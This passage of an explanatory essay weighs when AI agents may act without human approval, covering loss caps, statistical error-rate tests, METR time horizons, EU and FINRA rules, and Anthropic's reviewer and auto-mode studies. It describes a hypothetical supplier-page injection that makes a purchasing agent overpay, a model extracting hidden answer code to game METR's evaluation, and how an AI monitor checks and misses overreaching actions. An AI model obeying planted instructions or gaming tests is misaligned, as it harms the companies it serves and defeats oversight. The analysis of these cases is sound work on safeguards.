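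An average can also hide the risk of a very large loss. An expected harm of $8 could mean a one-in-ten chance of losing $80 or a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $800,000, and a small company might not survive the larger loss. A cap on losses rules out that second case. The formula also treats all actions alike, although reviewing the ones that are hard to reverse would help a company more than reviewing a random selection. Darapaneni and colleagues accept this point and recommend a separate level of autonomy for each class of action. They add that the law may require review of some actions whatever the cost.

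The sample policy is stricter than the formula. It lets an agent read and draft alone but sends every order, however small, to a person because it treats orders as irreversible. Yet if a mistaken order can cost at most $5 and a review costs $10, the formula would let the agent place the order without review. A low enough cap on losses can therefore replace reversibility, provided it limits the total and not just the loss from each order.

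### When undoing isn't enough

Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. It reads an instruction, planted on a supplier's web page, to ignore a rival's quotes, and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Each order is within the limit, but together they could total 2 million rupees.

Supporters of the view can reply that the company should also limit the agent's total spending per day or per task, and the combined spending of all its agents, since two agents could divide a large purchase into orders that each fall below the limit. This would stop a sudden burst of orders but not a steady 20% overpayment, because any budget large enough for a busy month leaves room for inflated prices in a quiet one. Someone would have to compare the prices with the market to catch the overpayment, which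 brings back the cost of checking.

Disclosure is harder to undo, because nobody can make a recipient forget what they have read. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes standard reversibility classes for agent actions, does not count a restored file as proof that a disclosure has been undone. Even actions in Dayos's lowest tier can lead to disclosure. The company describes every action in that tier as reversible, and the tier includes requests for access to systems. If an agent gives access to the wrong person, an engineer can withdraw it, but that person may already have copied the files.

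The usual safeguard is to treat any message that leaves the company as irreversible and to restrict where the agent can send data. Terminal 3 never shows its agent salaries or bank details, so the agent can't leak them. These measures work well for payroll but are awkward for a freight broker, because every quote goes to someone outside the company. The broker could let the agent fill in only a price, route and date, and reply only to the customer who asked. That would prevent most leaks, though the broker may still have to honour a price that is too low.

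A mistake can be undone only if someone notices it in time. The calculation with $30 repairs holds only if the company always does. If it notices only half of the wrong orders while it can still cancel them, the expected harm rises from $3 to $5.50 and the best unreviewed share falls from 78% to 27%. An action that can be undone in principle may therefore need almost as much review as one that can't.

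A company will learn of some mistakes without checking for them. An employee whose password reset fails will complain within minutes, and warehouse staff will notice 10,000 boxes they didn't need. But customers complain when a quote is too high, not when it is too low, and a supplier has no reason to report an overpayment. The company has to check for errors like these while it can still undo them. If a supplier accepts returns for 14 days, a weekly audit leaves time to act, but a monthly one often doesn't.

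A mistake in a literature review is easy to correct until somebody relies on it. A laboratory could therefore let agents write reviews freely and require a check before anyone commits money or laboratory time based on one. This works only if the review is clearly labelled as unchecked and the label stays attached when someone copies a paragraph into a grant application.

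## The case for releasing only work that has passed a measured test

Some researchers argue that permission to act without review should depend on an agent's measured error rate, because agents doing the same task can differ in reliability. Suppose two agents reconcile bank statements with a company's ledger, and one gets 1% of the reconciliations wrong while the other gets 15% wrong. Their work is equally easy to check and correct, so a company that looks only at the kind of task would treat them alike. Asking the agents how sure they are may not help, because the worse one can be just as confident.

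The company first sets an error tolerance, the highest error rate it will accept in work released without review. Experts then grade a sample of the agent's work by the standard they apply to their own work. The company stops reviewing only if the sample shows, with high confidence, that the error rate is below the tolerance. Until then a person reviews everything, however capable the agent seems. The evidence comes from this agent doing this company's tasks, so the company doesn't need to understand how the agent works.

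The idea comes from earlier work in machine learning. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, so its designers can accept fewer answers in exchange for higher accuracy. In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, designers train a model to account for the human expert's skill and hand over the cases the expert would handle better. A company that rents a finished agent usually can't retrain it, but it can still measure the agent's errors. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, turn such measurements into a full procedure for deciding what to release.

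### How large the sample has to be

If experts grade 20 reconciliations and find no errors, the company has learned little. An agent that gets 5% wrong would still get 20 in a row right 36% of the time. In general, an agent with error rate α gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − α)^n. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below α, the company needs enough cases to bring this probability down to 5%:

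(1 − α)^n ≤ 0.05

| Error tolerance | Cases needed if experts find no errors | Cases needed if they find one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These are minimum sample sizes, and a good agent can easily fail such a small test. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 59 cases. The company also has to fix the sample size beforehand. If it finds one error in 59 cases and then extends the test to 93, an agent with a 5% error rate has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

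The tolerated error rate should depend on what an error costs. In the earlier reconciliation example, a $50 check caught 80% of errors and a person could redo the work for $200. If each missed error costs $10,000, checking every result is worthwhile unless the agent's error rate is below about 0.64%. It takes at least 469 error-free cases to show that the rate is that low. If each missed error costs only $1,000, the break-even rate is 7.8%, and 37 error-free cases are enough.

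### How Cho and Sun choose what to release

A company rarely has to choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing. It can release the answers that look most reliable and escalate the rest, but it has to find out how reliable they really are. Cho and Sun's procedure has six steps:

1. Generate and verify. One AI model, the generator, drafts an answer. A second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback, which the generator uses to revise the answer.
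2. List the possible release rules. A release rule decides which answers go out without review and which tasks go to a person. Here, each rule combines a score threshold with a limit on the number of rounds. With a threshold of 0.95 and a limit of three, the workflow releases the first answer that scores at least 0.95, and escalates the task if no answer does so within three rounds.
3. Grade pilot answers. The company runs the workflow on a sample of its tasks and picks one of the thresholds at random for each. Whenever an answer reaches the threshold, an expert marks it right or wrong. The pilot ends once the experts have graded a number of answers that the company fixed in advance.
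4. Test each rule. Suppose a rule would have released 100 of the graded answers, one of which was wrong. If its true error rate were 5%, the binomial distribution gives a 3.7% chance of seeing one error or none. The lower this probability, the stronger the evidence that the true rate is below 5%.
5. Correct for testing many rules. Three thresholds and ten round limits make 30 rules, and an unsafe one could pass by luck. If all 30 had error rates right at the tolerance, and each had a 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 96% of the time if the tests were independent. Cho and Sun use a version of Holm's method, which makes each test stricter so that the total chance of passing any unsafe rule stays at or below 10%.
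6. Choose a rule. Among the rules that pass, the company picks the one with the highest estimated automation rate, which is the share of tasks released without human review. If no rule passes, experts handle every task.

With a 5% tolerance and 90% confidence, a single rule needs 45 graded answers without an error. With 30 rules to test, the correction in step 5 means that a ten-round rule needs at least 88 to be the first to pass, and the example's one error in 100 is no longer good enough.

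Cho and Sun prove that, with these settings, the pilot has at least a 90% chance of producing a rule whose error rate is within the tolerance. This holds for any number of graded answers, even if the verifier's scores are unreliable. But the later tasks must come from the same mix as the pilot tasks, and the two models must stay the same. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate. A rule could have a 2% error rate overall and a 20% error rate on Japanese filings, so a company that cares about Japanese filings has to test them separately.

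### Why close calls need so many graded answers

The closer the true error rate is to the tolerance, the more answers the experts have to grade. In a sample of n answers, the observed error rate typically differs from the true rate e by about √(e(1 − e)/n). To show that e is below the tolerance, the company needs this difference to be small compared with Δ, the margin between e and the tolerance. The required sample is therefore roughly proportional to e(1 − e)/Δ² when e is close to the tolerance. If the margin is half as large, the experts have to grade about four times as many answers.

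Cho and Sun confirmed this in a simulation with a 10% tolerance. To have a 90% chance of choosing a rule that released at least 90% of tasks, they needed 600 graded answers when the true error rate was 5% and 16,300 when it was 9%. A better agent can therefore save expert time even before release, because experts can grade fewer answers to show that it is good enough.

More AI runs can't replace the experts' grades. Cho and Sun prove this with two hypothetical workflows that produce the same answers and verifier scores, but whose answers experts would reject at different rates. The company can't tell them apart until an expert grades their answers, however often it runs them. The inverse-square relationship therefore applies to any procedure with this kind of guarantee, even one that chooses cleverly which answers to grade.

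### A test on financial questions

Cho and Sun tried their method on 8,495 questions about company reports from MultiHiertt, a public benchmark. One question asks how fast a division's service sales grew in the year when its product sales were highest, so the generator has to find the right year and rows before it calculates the growth rate. The generator's answers were right 54% of the time in the first round and 89% by the tenth. Releasing every tenth-round answer would have meant an 11% error rate, above the 5% tolerance.

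The researchers set aside 1,000 questions to measure the results and ran 30 simulated pilots for each number of graded answers. For comparison, they tried rules that used no expert grades and released an answer after several high verifier scores in a row.

| How the release rule was chosen | Automation rate | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 graded answers | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 3,000 graded answers | 17.50% | 1.20% |
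| 5,000 graded answers | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores of at least 0.90 in a row | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores of at least 0.95 in a row | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.30% | 0% |

Repeated high scores were a poor substitute for grading. Rules that accepted scores below 1 released 77% to 87% of the answers but exceeded the tolerance, while rules that required repeated perfect scores released almost nothing. Companies that release work based on a second model's confidence score, without auditing any of it, risk the same failures.

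The averages in the first three rows don't show that the result was all-or-nothing. With 1,000 graded answers, 27 of the 30 pilots found no rule that passed, and the other three chose the same rule: release the first answer with a perfect score, within ten rounds. That rule released answers to 250 of the 1,000 test questions, with three errors. With 5,000 graded answers, 29 of the 30 pilots chose it. The extra grading made the company much more likely to find out that a quarter of the work was safe to release, though it didn't improve the agent.

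The pilots needed so many graded answers partly because most of the grades went to the looser thresholds, which answers reached far more often. Judging by the release rates, no more than about 130 of the first 1,000 grades were for answers with a perfect score. A company could avoid much of this grading by using a small first sample to pick one rule, then testing only that rule on fresh tasks. If the rule's true error rate is 1.2%, it would pass a test of 200 graded answers more than 95% of the time, at the same 90% confidence.

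On the 1,676 hardest questions, most of which required at least three calculations, no rule passed at the 5% tolerance in any of the 30 pilots, even with 800 graded answers. The perfect-score rule had an error rate of only 1.48% on the questions available for the pilots, but it released only 18% of them, so there were probably never enough graded answers to reach the 88 error-free grades required. At a 10% tolerance, the rule required only 43 error-free grades and passed in 22 of the 30 pilots.

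The hard questions also show why a company can't assume that more rounds of revision help. At a threshold of 0.90, 13% of the answers that passed in the first round were wrong, compared with 25% of those that first passed later. The feedback may have led the generator to produce answers that passed the verifier but were still wrong. When a perfect score was required, later answers were wrong less often, with two errors among 238 answers, compared with two among the 32 that passed in the first round.

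The study probably understates what a company could automate now, because its generator was a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning turned off, although a stronger model verified its work. But the test was easier than real work in other ways. Cho and Sun compared the answers with the benchmark's, which they had partly corrected with an AI agent's help, rather than having experts grade them. They also removed 377 questions that had no reliable answer. Analysts face some questions of this kind in real work, and experts may disagree about whether the agent handled them well.

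How much work the company could release depended heavily on the tolerance it chose. At 5%, it could release a quarter of the work. At 6%, the rule requiring five scores of at least 0.95 would have met the tolerance on the test questions and released three quarters of the work, but the margin was so small that the company would have needed a great many grades to prove the rule met the tolerance. A company should therefore work out what errors cost before it settles on a round number like 5%.

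### Task length as a guide to what will pass

A company can't run a pilot for every task, so it needs a way to guess which tasks agents are likely to pass. One guide is how long the task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure to track AI progress. METR gives agents more than a hundred software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

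Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures from METR's data for models released up to April 2026, including these:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Horizons have been doubling about every four months, so today's models can probably handle longer tasks. The gap between the 50% and 80% columns matters more for deciding what to review. An agent that completes day-long tasks half the time may reach 80% success only on hour-long tasks, and few companies would accept one failure in five without review.

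METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve for the early Mythos Preview gives horizons of about 27 minutes at 95% success and between three and four minutes at 99%, but these figures are only illustrative. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so task length in that range is a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed.

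Length is also a crude guide for longer tasks. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew only the average would not know which third it could safely hand over. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running trained models.

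Success on benchmarks may not carry over to a company's own work, either. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that software can grade. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations are not METR's measurements, and real tasks may include some that nobody could complete, but a gap this large is a good reason to run a pilot.

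In November 2026, METR extended its measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly but remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A freight planner can therefore expect an agent to do better at solving a routing problem than at deciding which markets to enter, even if each task would take an afternoon.

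### How errors add up over many steps

Long tasks are harder partly because they give an agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error only 61% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). At 95% per step, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 36%. An agent must get each step right about 99.9% of the time to have a 95% chance of completing 50 steps without an error.

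Testing an agent one step at a time therefore takes many cases. Showing that a single step has an error rate below 0.1% takes at least 2,995 cases, while showing that the whole job has an error rate below 5% takes 59, provided experts can grade the finished job. Testing single steps is still useful for finding where an agent goes wrong, and for steps such as payments, where a correction afterwards may come too late.

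The steps in a real job are rarely independent. Suppose an agent gets all 50 steps right on 99% of jobs and all 50 wrong on the rest, perhaps because it can't read one supplier's file format. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 99% of jobs instead of the 61% expected if errors were independent. Agents can also notice and fix some of their own mistakes. The simple calculation therefore justifies measuring how often an agent completes the whole job, but can't reliably predict the result.

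### Errors too rare to appear in a pilot

An error rate, like the average harm in the earlier formula, can hide a rare, very large loss, such as a $2 million transfer to a fraudster. To show with 95% confidence that such a transfer happens less than once in 100,000 payments, the company would need about 300,000 payments without one. Few companies could run a pilot that large, and the agent might be out of date before it ended.

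The company can learn more by testing the agent on simulated fraud, such as 59 invoices with altered bank details. If the agent stops all of them, the company can be 95% confident that the agent would miss fewer than 5% of similar invoices. The test doesn't show how often real fraudsters will try, or whether they will use a different method. A measured error rate therefore works best for frequent, moderate errors, combined with a cap on losses from rare, large ones.

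### When the work or the agent changes

The guarantee no longer holds if the work changes. Suppose an agent passes its test with an error rate of 1.2%, and the company then takes on customers whose reports follow unfamiliar accounting rules. If their questions make up a tenth of the released answers and the agent gets 40% of them wrong, the overall error rate rises to 5.1%. The change may not show up in the verifier's scores.

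A new model also requires a new test, even if it is better on average, because it may fail on different tasks and its verifier scores may mean something different. This is a burden when providers release models every few months. Some companies may keep an older agent that has passed the test rather than switch to a newer one that hasn't. Continued audits after release can catch some changes in where an agent fails or what its scores mean.

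An agent may also do well on a test without being able to do the work. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in its evaluation more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. A company can reduce this risk by testing the agent on ordinary work and keeping the experts' grades where the agent can't reach them.

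### What the grading costs

For most companies, the largest cost of a pilot is expert time. Cho and Sun spent about $317 on AI models to produce and score all their answers. If an expert charged $50 to grade each answer, grading 5,000 answers would cost $250,000. Each answer later released without review saves $50, so the company would have to release 5,000 answers this way to recover the cost. At an automation rate of 25%, it would need 20,000 tasks, which is reasonable for a large bank but not for a small freight broker.

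The test costs much less if people already review all the agent's work. The company then only needs to record each verdict and the verifier's score, and these records gradually provide the evidence for reducing review. The evidence is reliable only if reviewers catch the errors. If they catch only half, an agent with a true error rate of 8% will appear to have a rate of 4%, and could pass a test that allows 5%. The company should either have more careful graders check the pilot, or plant known errors to measure how many its reviewers miss and then lower the error rate the test allows to match.

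A pilot is of little use when experts can't grade the work promptly, as with loan approvals, or can't agree on the grade, as with the choice of a research question.

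## The dispute over human approval

A company that can't measure an agent's error rate can still have a person approve each decision. Some people would require approval for every consequential decision even if the agent had passed a test, because a low error rate doesn't determine who is responsible for the remaining errors. Others would drop approval wherever it costs more than the errors it prevents. Most of the rules require oversight but not approval of each action, so regulation supports requiring approval less than it may seem to.

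### The case for approval

If a loan officer has to sign an AI agent's refusal of a loan, the applicant can ask the officer for reasons, and the bank can discipline an officer who signs without opening the file. The officer therefore has a reason to open it. An agent has no job or licence to lose, so a bank that lets it decide alone gives up this incentive.

Some would add that the bank owes the applicant a human judgment, however accurate the agent becomes. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, connects the EU's limits on automated decisions with human dignity and the idea that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision.

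Agents also lack tacit knowledge, which is what experienced employees know but nobody has written down. Greg Ruppert, an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, made this point in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* in January 2026. An accounts clerk, for example, may know that one supplier never announces new bank details by email, and so stop a payment that satisfies every written rule.

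*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users give up control. Steps that are harmless separately can do damage together, and an outsider who hijacks an agent can use all the access its owner gave it. The paper cites a night in 1980 when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and it took people comparing different warning systems to discover the false alarm.

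Some evidence suggests that people want to stay in charge, although it predates modern agents. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019), Lubars and Tan collected about 1,000 responses from Americans on an online work platform, each about one of 100 tasks. Respondents chose among four arrangements, from no AI to full automation. The average response did not favour full automation for any task. The most popular arrangement was for a person to lead and the AI to assist, which gives the AI a smaller role than leading and asking for confirmation.

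The survey gives less support to the argument from accountability. Among other questions about risk, respondents rated whether someone should be held accountable for mistakes, but those ratings did not significantly predict how much they wanted to delegate. Trust in the AI was the best predictor, so people's reluctance may fade as agents improve. Each task had only about ten responses, and respondents often disagreed with one another.

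### What the rules require

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, lists agents acting "without human validation and approval" among the risks to investors and firms. It doesn't prohibit this, but suggests that firms "may wish to consider" where to put a person in the loop, how to track agents' actions and how to restrict them. Ruppert's article likewise creates no new requirements. The binding rule is FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires a firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. A brokerage could presumably let an agent act alone if it could defend its supervision as reasonable.

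Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that books trucks or reconciles ledgers would generally not be covered. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

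Article 14 requires human confirmation before action only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. A lender might meet that standard by having a person approve each loan refusal, or by monitoring the system closely and having a working stop button.

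These rules do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies and comes closer to requiring a human decision. According to GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR*, people have the right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by software if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that uses an exception must still safeguard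 the person's rights. The safeguards may include a right to human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

A refused borrower could exercise that right after the agent has decided, so even Article 22 doesn't always require approval in advance. Because it protects individuals, it will also rarely affect an agent's dealings with a haulage company. The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 with its own Articles 22A to 22D (EdLaw, *Automated individual decision-making*).

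The EU may change Article 22 too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a separate Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would turn a prohibition into a permission and could reduce human intervention to a formality. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that the member states' first compromise draft had dropped the change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but Parliament had not yet settled its own.

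Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, but even they don't call for approval of every action. They accept semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, and think these offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Singapore's voluntary framework goes further on approval, recommending it before any irreversible action.

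### The case against approving everything

Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every agent action. It argues that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits" and that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor agents and step in. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it also offers some evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This doesn't show that intervening less helped, because the models and the product improved over the same months.

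Agents can also stop to ask for human input. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent also won't ask about an instruction if it doesn't realise it has misunderstood it, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that less oversight leaves more room for such misunderstandings.

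The economic argument concerns the reviewer's time, which limited the possible speed-up to 3.7 times on the figures from Patwardhan and colleagues. If an accountant needs four hours to prepare a set of audit papers and a senior colleague needs one hour to review an agent's version, the speed-up can't exceed four times, however fast the agent is. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) identifies this as a case of Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that the part of a job a tool can't speed up limits the speed of the whole.

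Agents are already fast enough for this limit to matter. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test on auditors' working papers, the median agent run took between seven and 12 minutes, while auditors would have needed an estimated two to 12 hours. Those figures leave out senior review and corrections. The table shows how review affects the four-hour task.

| Agent's time | Speed-up if a person reviews everything | Speed-up if a person reviews one result in four |
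|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2.0 times | 3.2 times |
| 10 minutes | 3.4 times | 9.6 times |
| 1 minute | 3.9 times | 15 times |
| Instant | 4 times | 16 times |

A company with a ten-minute agent would gain little from a faster one, but could nearly triple its speed by reviewing only a quarter of the results instead of all of them. These figures are upper limits, because they assume the agent's work never needs redoing. If a fifth of the papers fail review and the accountant redoes them from scratch, the ten-minute agent with full review is only about twice as fast as the accountant.

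Supporters of approval have two good replies. First, a senior colleague would often review the accountant's papers too, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge about the tasks in their own test. If that review also takes an hour, the original process takes five hours and the maximum speedup rises from four times to five. Second, the company can shorten the review instead of skipping it. If the agent lists a source beside every figure and this cuts the review to 20 minutes, the four-hour task can go up to 12 times as fast with a person still approving everything.

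How long a review should take depends on how often the agent errs. In Lijo's model, a reviewer needs an average of κ minutes to find an error if there is one. An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that gets through costs c minutes of work later. If the agent's error rate is q, the first minute of checking has a chance of roughly q/κ of finding an error, which would save c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if:

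q(c − R)/κ > 1, or q > κ/(c − R)

With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is an error rate of about 0.85%. If the agent's error rate is higher, the reviewer should keep checking until the chance of an undetected error falls to 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes if the agent errs 10% of the time, but less than one minute if it errs 1% of the time.

In this model, as the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the work gets faster but no more accurate, because the reviewer checks less. Accuracy improves only once the agent is good enough to need no review. Before then, a company that wants fewer errors has to make them easier to find or give the reviewer more reason to look. The model assumes that reviewers know the error rate. A reviewer who believes the agent is ten times more reliable than it is will save time on each task but let through far more errors.

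### The cost of waiting

Human approval also delays work. Suppose an agent prepares payments to suppliers, and a clerk can approve 400 a week. If 600 invoices arrive in one week, the clerk gets to the last 200 too late for an early-payment discount of $20 each, so the company loses $4,000.

If 1% of the payments are wrong and the clerk catches 80% of those, requiring approval for all 600 prevents 4.8 errors. The clerk's time costs $1,800, so approval is worthwhile if each error would cost more than $375. Adding the lost discounts raises that threshold to about $1,210.

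The company could avoid most of this by paying $900 for 20 hours of overtime at $45 an hour, which would bring the threshold back down to about $440. Delay is therefore a strong argument against approval only when reviewers are scarce or the work can't wait, as when a freight customer books elsewhere before the quote arrives. Catalini and colleagues expect the number of experienced people to grow much more slowly than the amount of work to check. If they are right, reviewers may well be scarce.

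### Who answers for a mistake

When an unreviewed agent harms a customer, the company that used it will often have to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. FINRA similarly says that its rules apply to a firm that uses AI just as they apply to one that uses any other tool.

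Opponents of universal approval conclude that accountability doesn't require a person to approve every decision. A company can make one manager responsible for an agent's limits, audits and results, much as a warehouse manager answers for forklift drivers without approving each lift. Supporters can reply that drivers also answer for themselves, which an agent can't do, so its manager would be solely responsible for thousands of decisions that nobody had looked at. Holding the company liable also does little for customers who never learn that they were wronged.

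A signature without real scrutiny doesn't solve this problem and gives the company very little protection. An employee who has to approve 480 payments in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. If one of them goes to a fraudster, the company can blame the employee who signed, but that person may have had no realistic chance of noticing the fraud.

Human approval may not be enough legally, either. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally decides. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that if a system causes harm, it will matter under the AI Act how closely the people overseeing it followed its instructions. The article adds that overseers need enough training and authority to question the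 system. A company that gives them neither can't rely on their approval for legal protection.

Insurance could pay for some mistakes whether or not anyone approved them, but companies can't assume they are covered. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer that offers cover might require approval of certain actions, or accept a measured error rate and a cap on losses instead. A company should check its insurer's terms before it removes a reviewer.

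The argument from dignity raises a similar problem about scrutiny. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 automated loan decisions a month and has 50 hours for human review. It could spend three minutes on every application, or it could let applicants contest the result and, if 50 do, spend an hour on each. The second option gives the people who ask for it much more human judgment. But some applicants with good grounds won't contest a refusal, because they don't know what went wrong or assume the computer is right. Reviewing every application in advance would protect them if three minutes is long enough to notice the mistake.

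Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many of an agent's errors reviewers catch. If the clerk who approves supplier payments catches 20% of the errors instead of 80%, an error has to cost $1,500 instead of $375 before approval is worthwhile, even if approval causes no delay. Approval rates don't measure how many errors reviewers catch. Users approve 93% of agents' permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, but a rate that high could mean either that the agents are nearly always right or that users have stopped reading the requests.

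## Whether human reviewers catch agents' errors

Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands when reviewing an agent's approval requests (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew that the firm was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in their approvals. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the request changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

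The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated check that can replace human approval in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943.

The testers also got worse as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more other requests. This decline is known as approval fatigue. Shorter shifts wouldn't have solved the problem, though, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

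Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own data might check more carefully. The work was also coding, where a dangerous command can be hard to read, while an accounts clerk may more easily notice an unfamiliar supplier. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of errors a clerk would catch, but it is low enough that a company shouldn't assume its own reviewers do well until it has tested them.

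### How auto mode works

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode allows some actions without a check, including reading files and editing files inside the user's project, where the developer can review and reverse the changes. A second AI model checks most other actions before they take effect. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.

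The second model blocks actions that would destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, or bypass safeguards on shared systems. It also checks what the user authorised. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", for example, the model stops the agent from deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

After the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if there is no user to ask.

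In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

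On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

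These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose that in each mode, 10 of 10,000 sessions did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions but 417 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill and in the work they did. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence.

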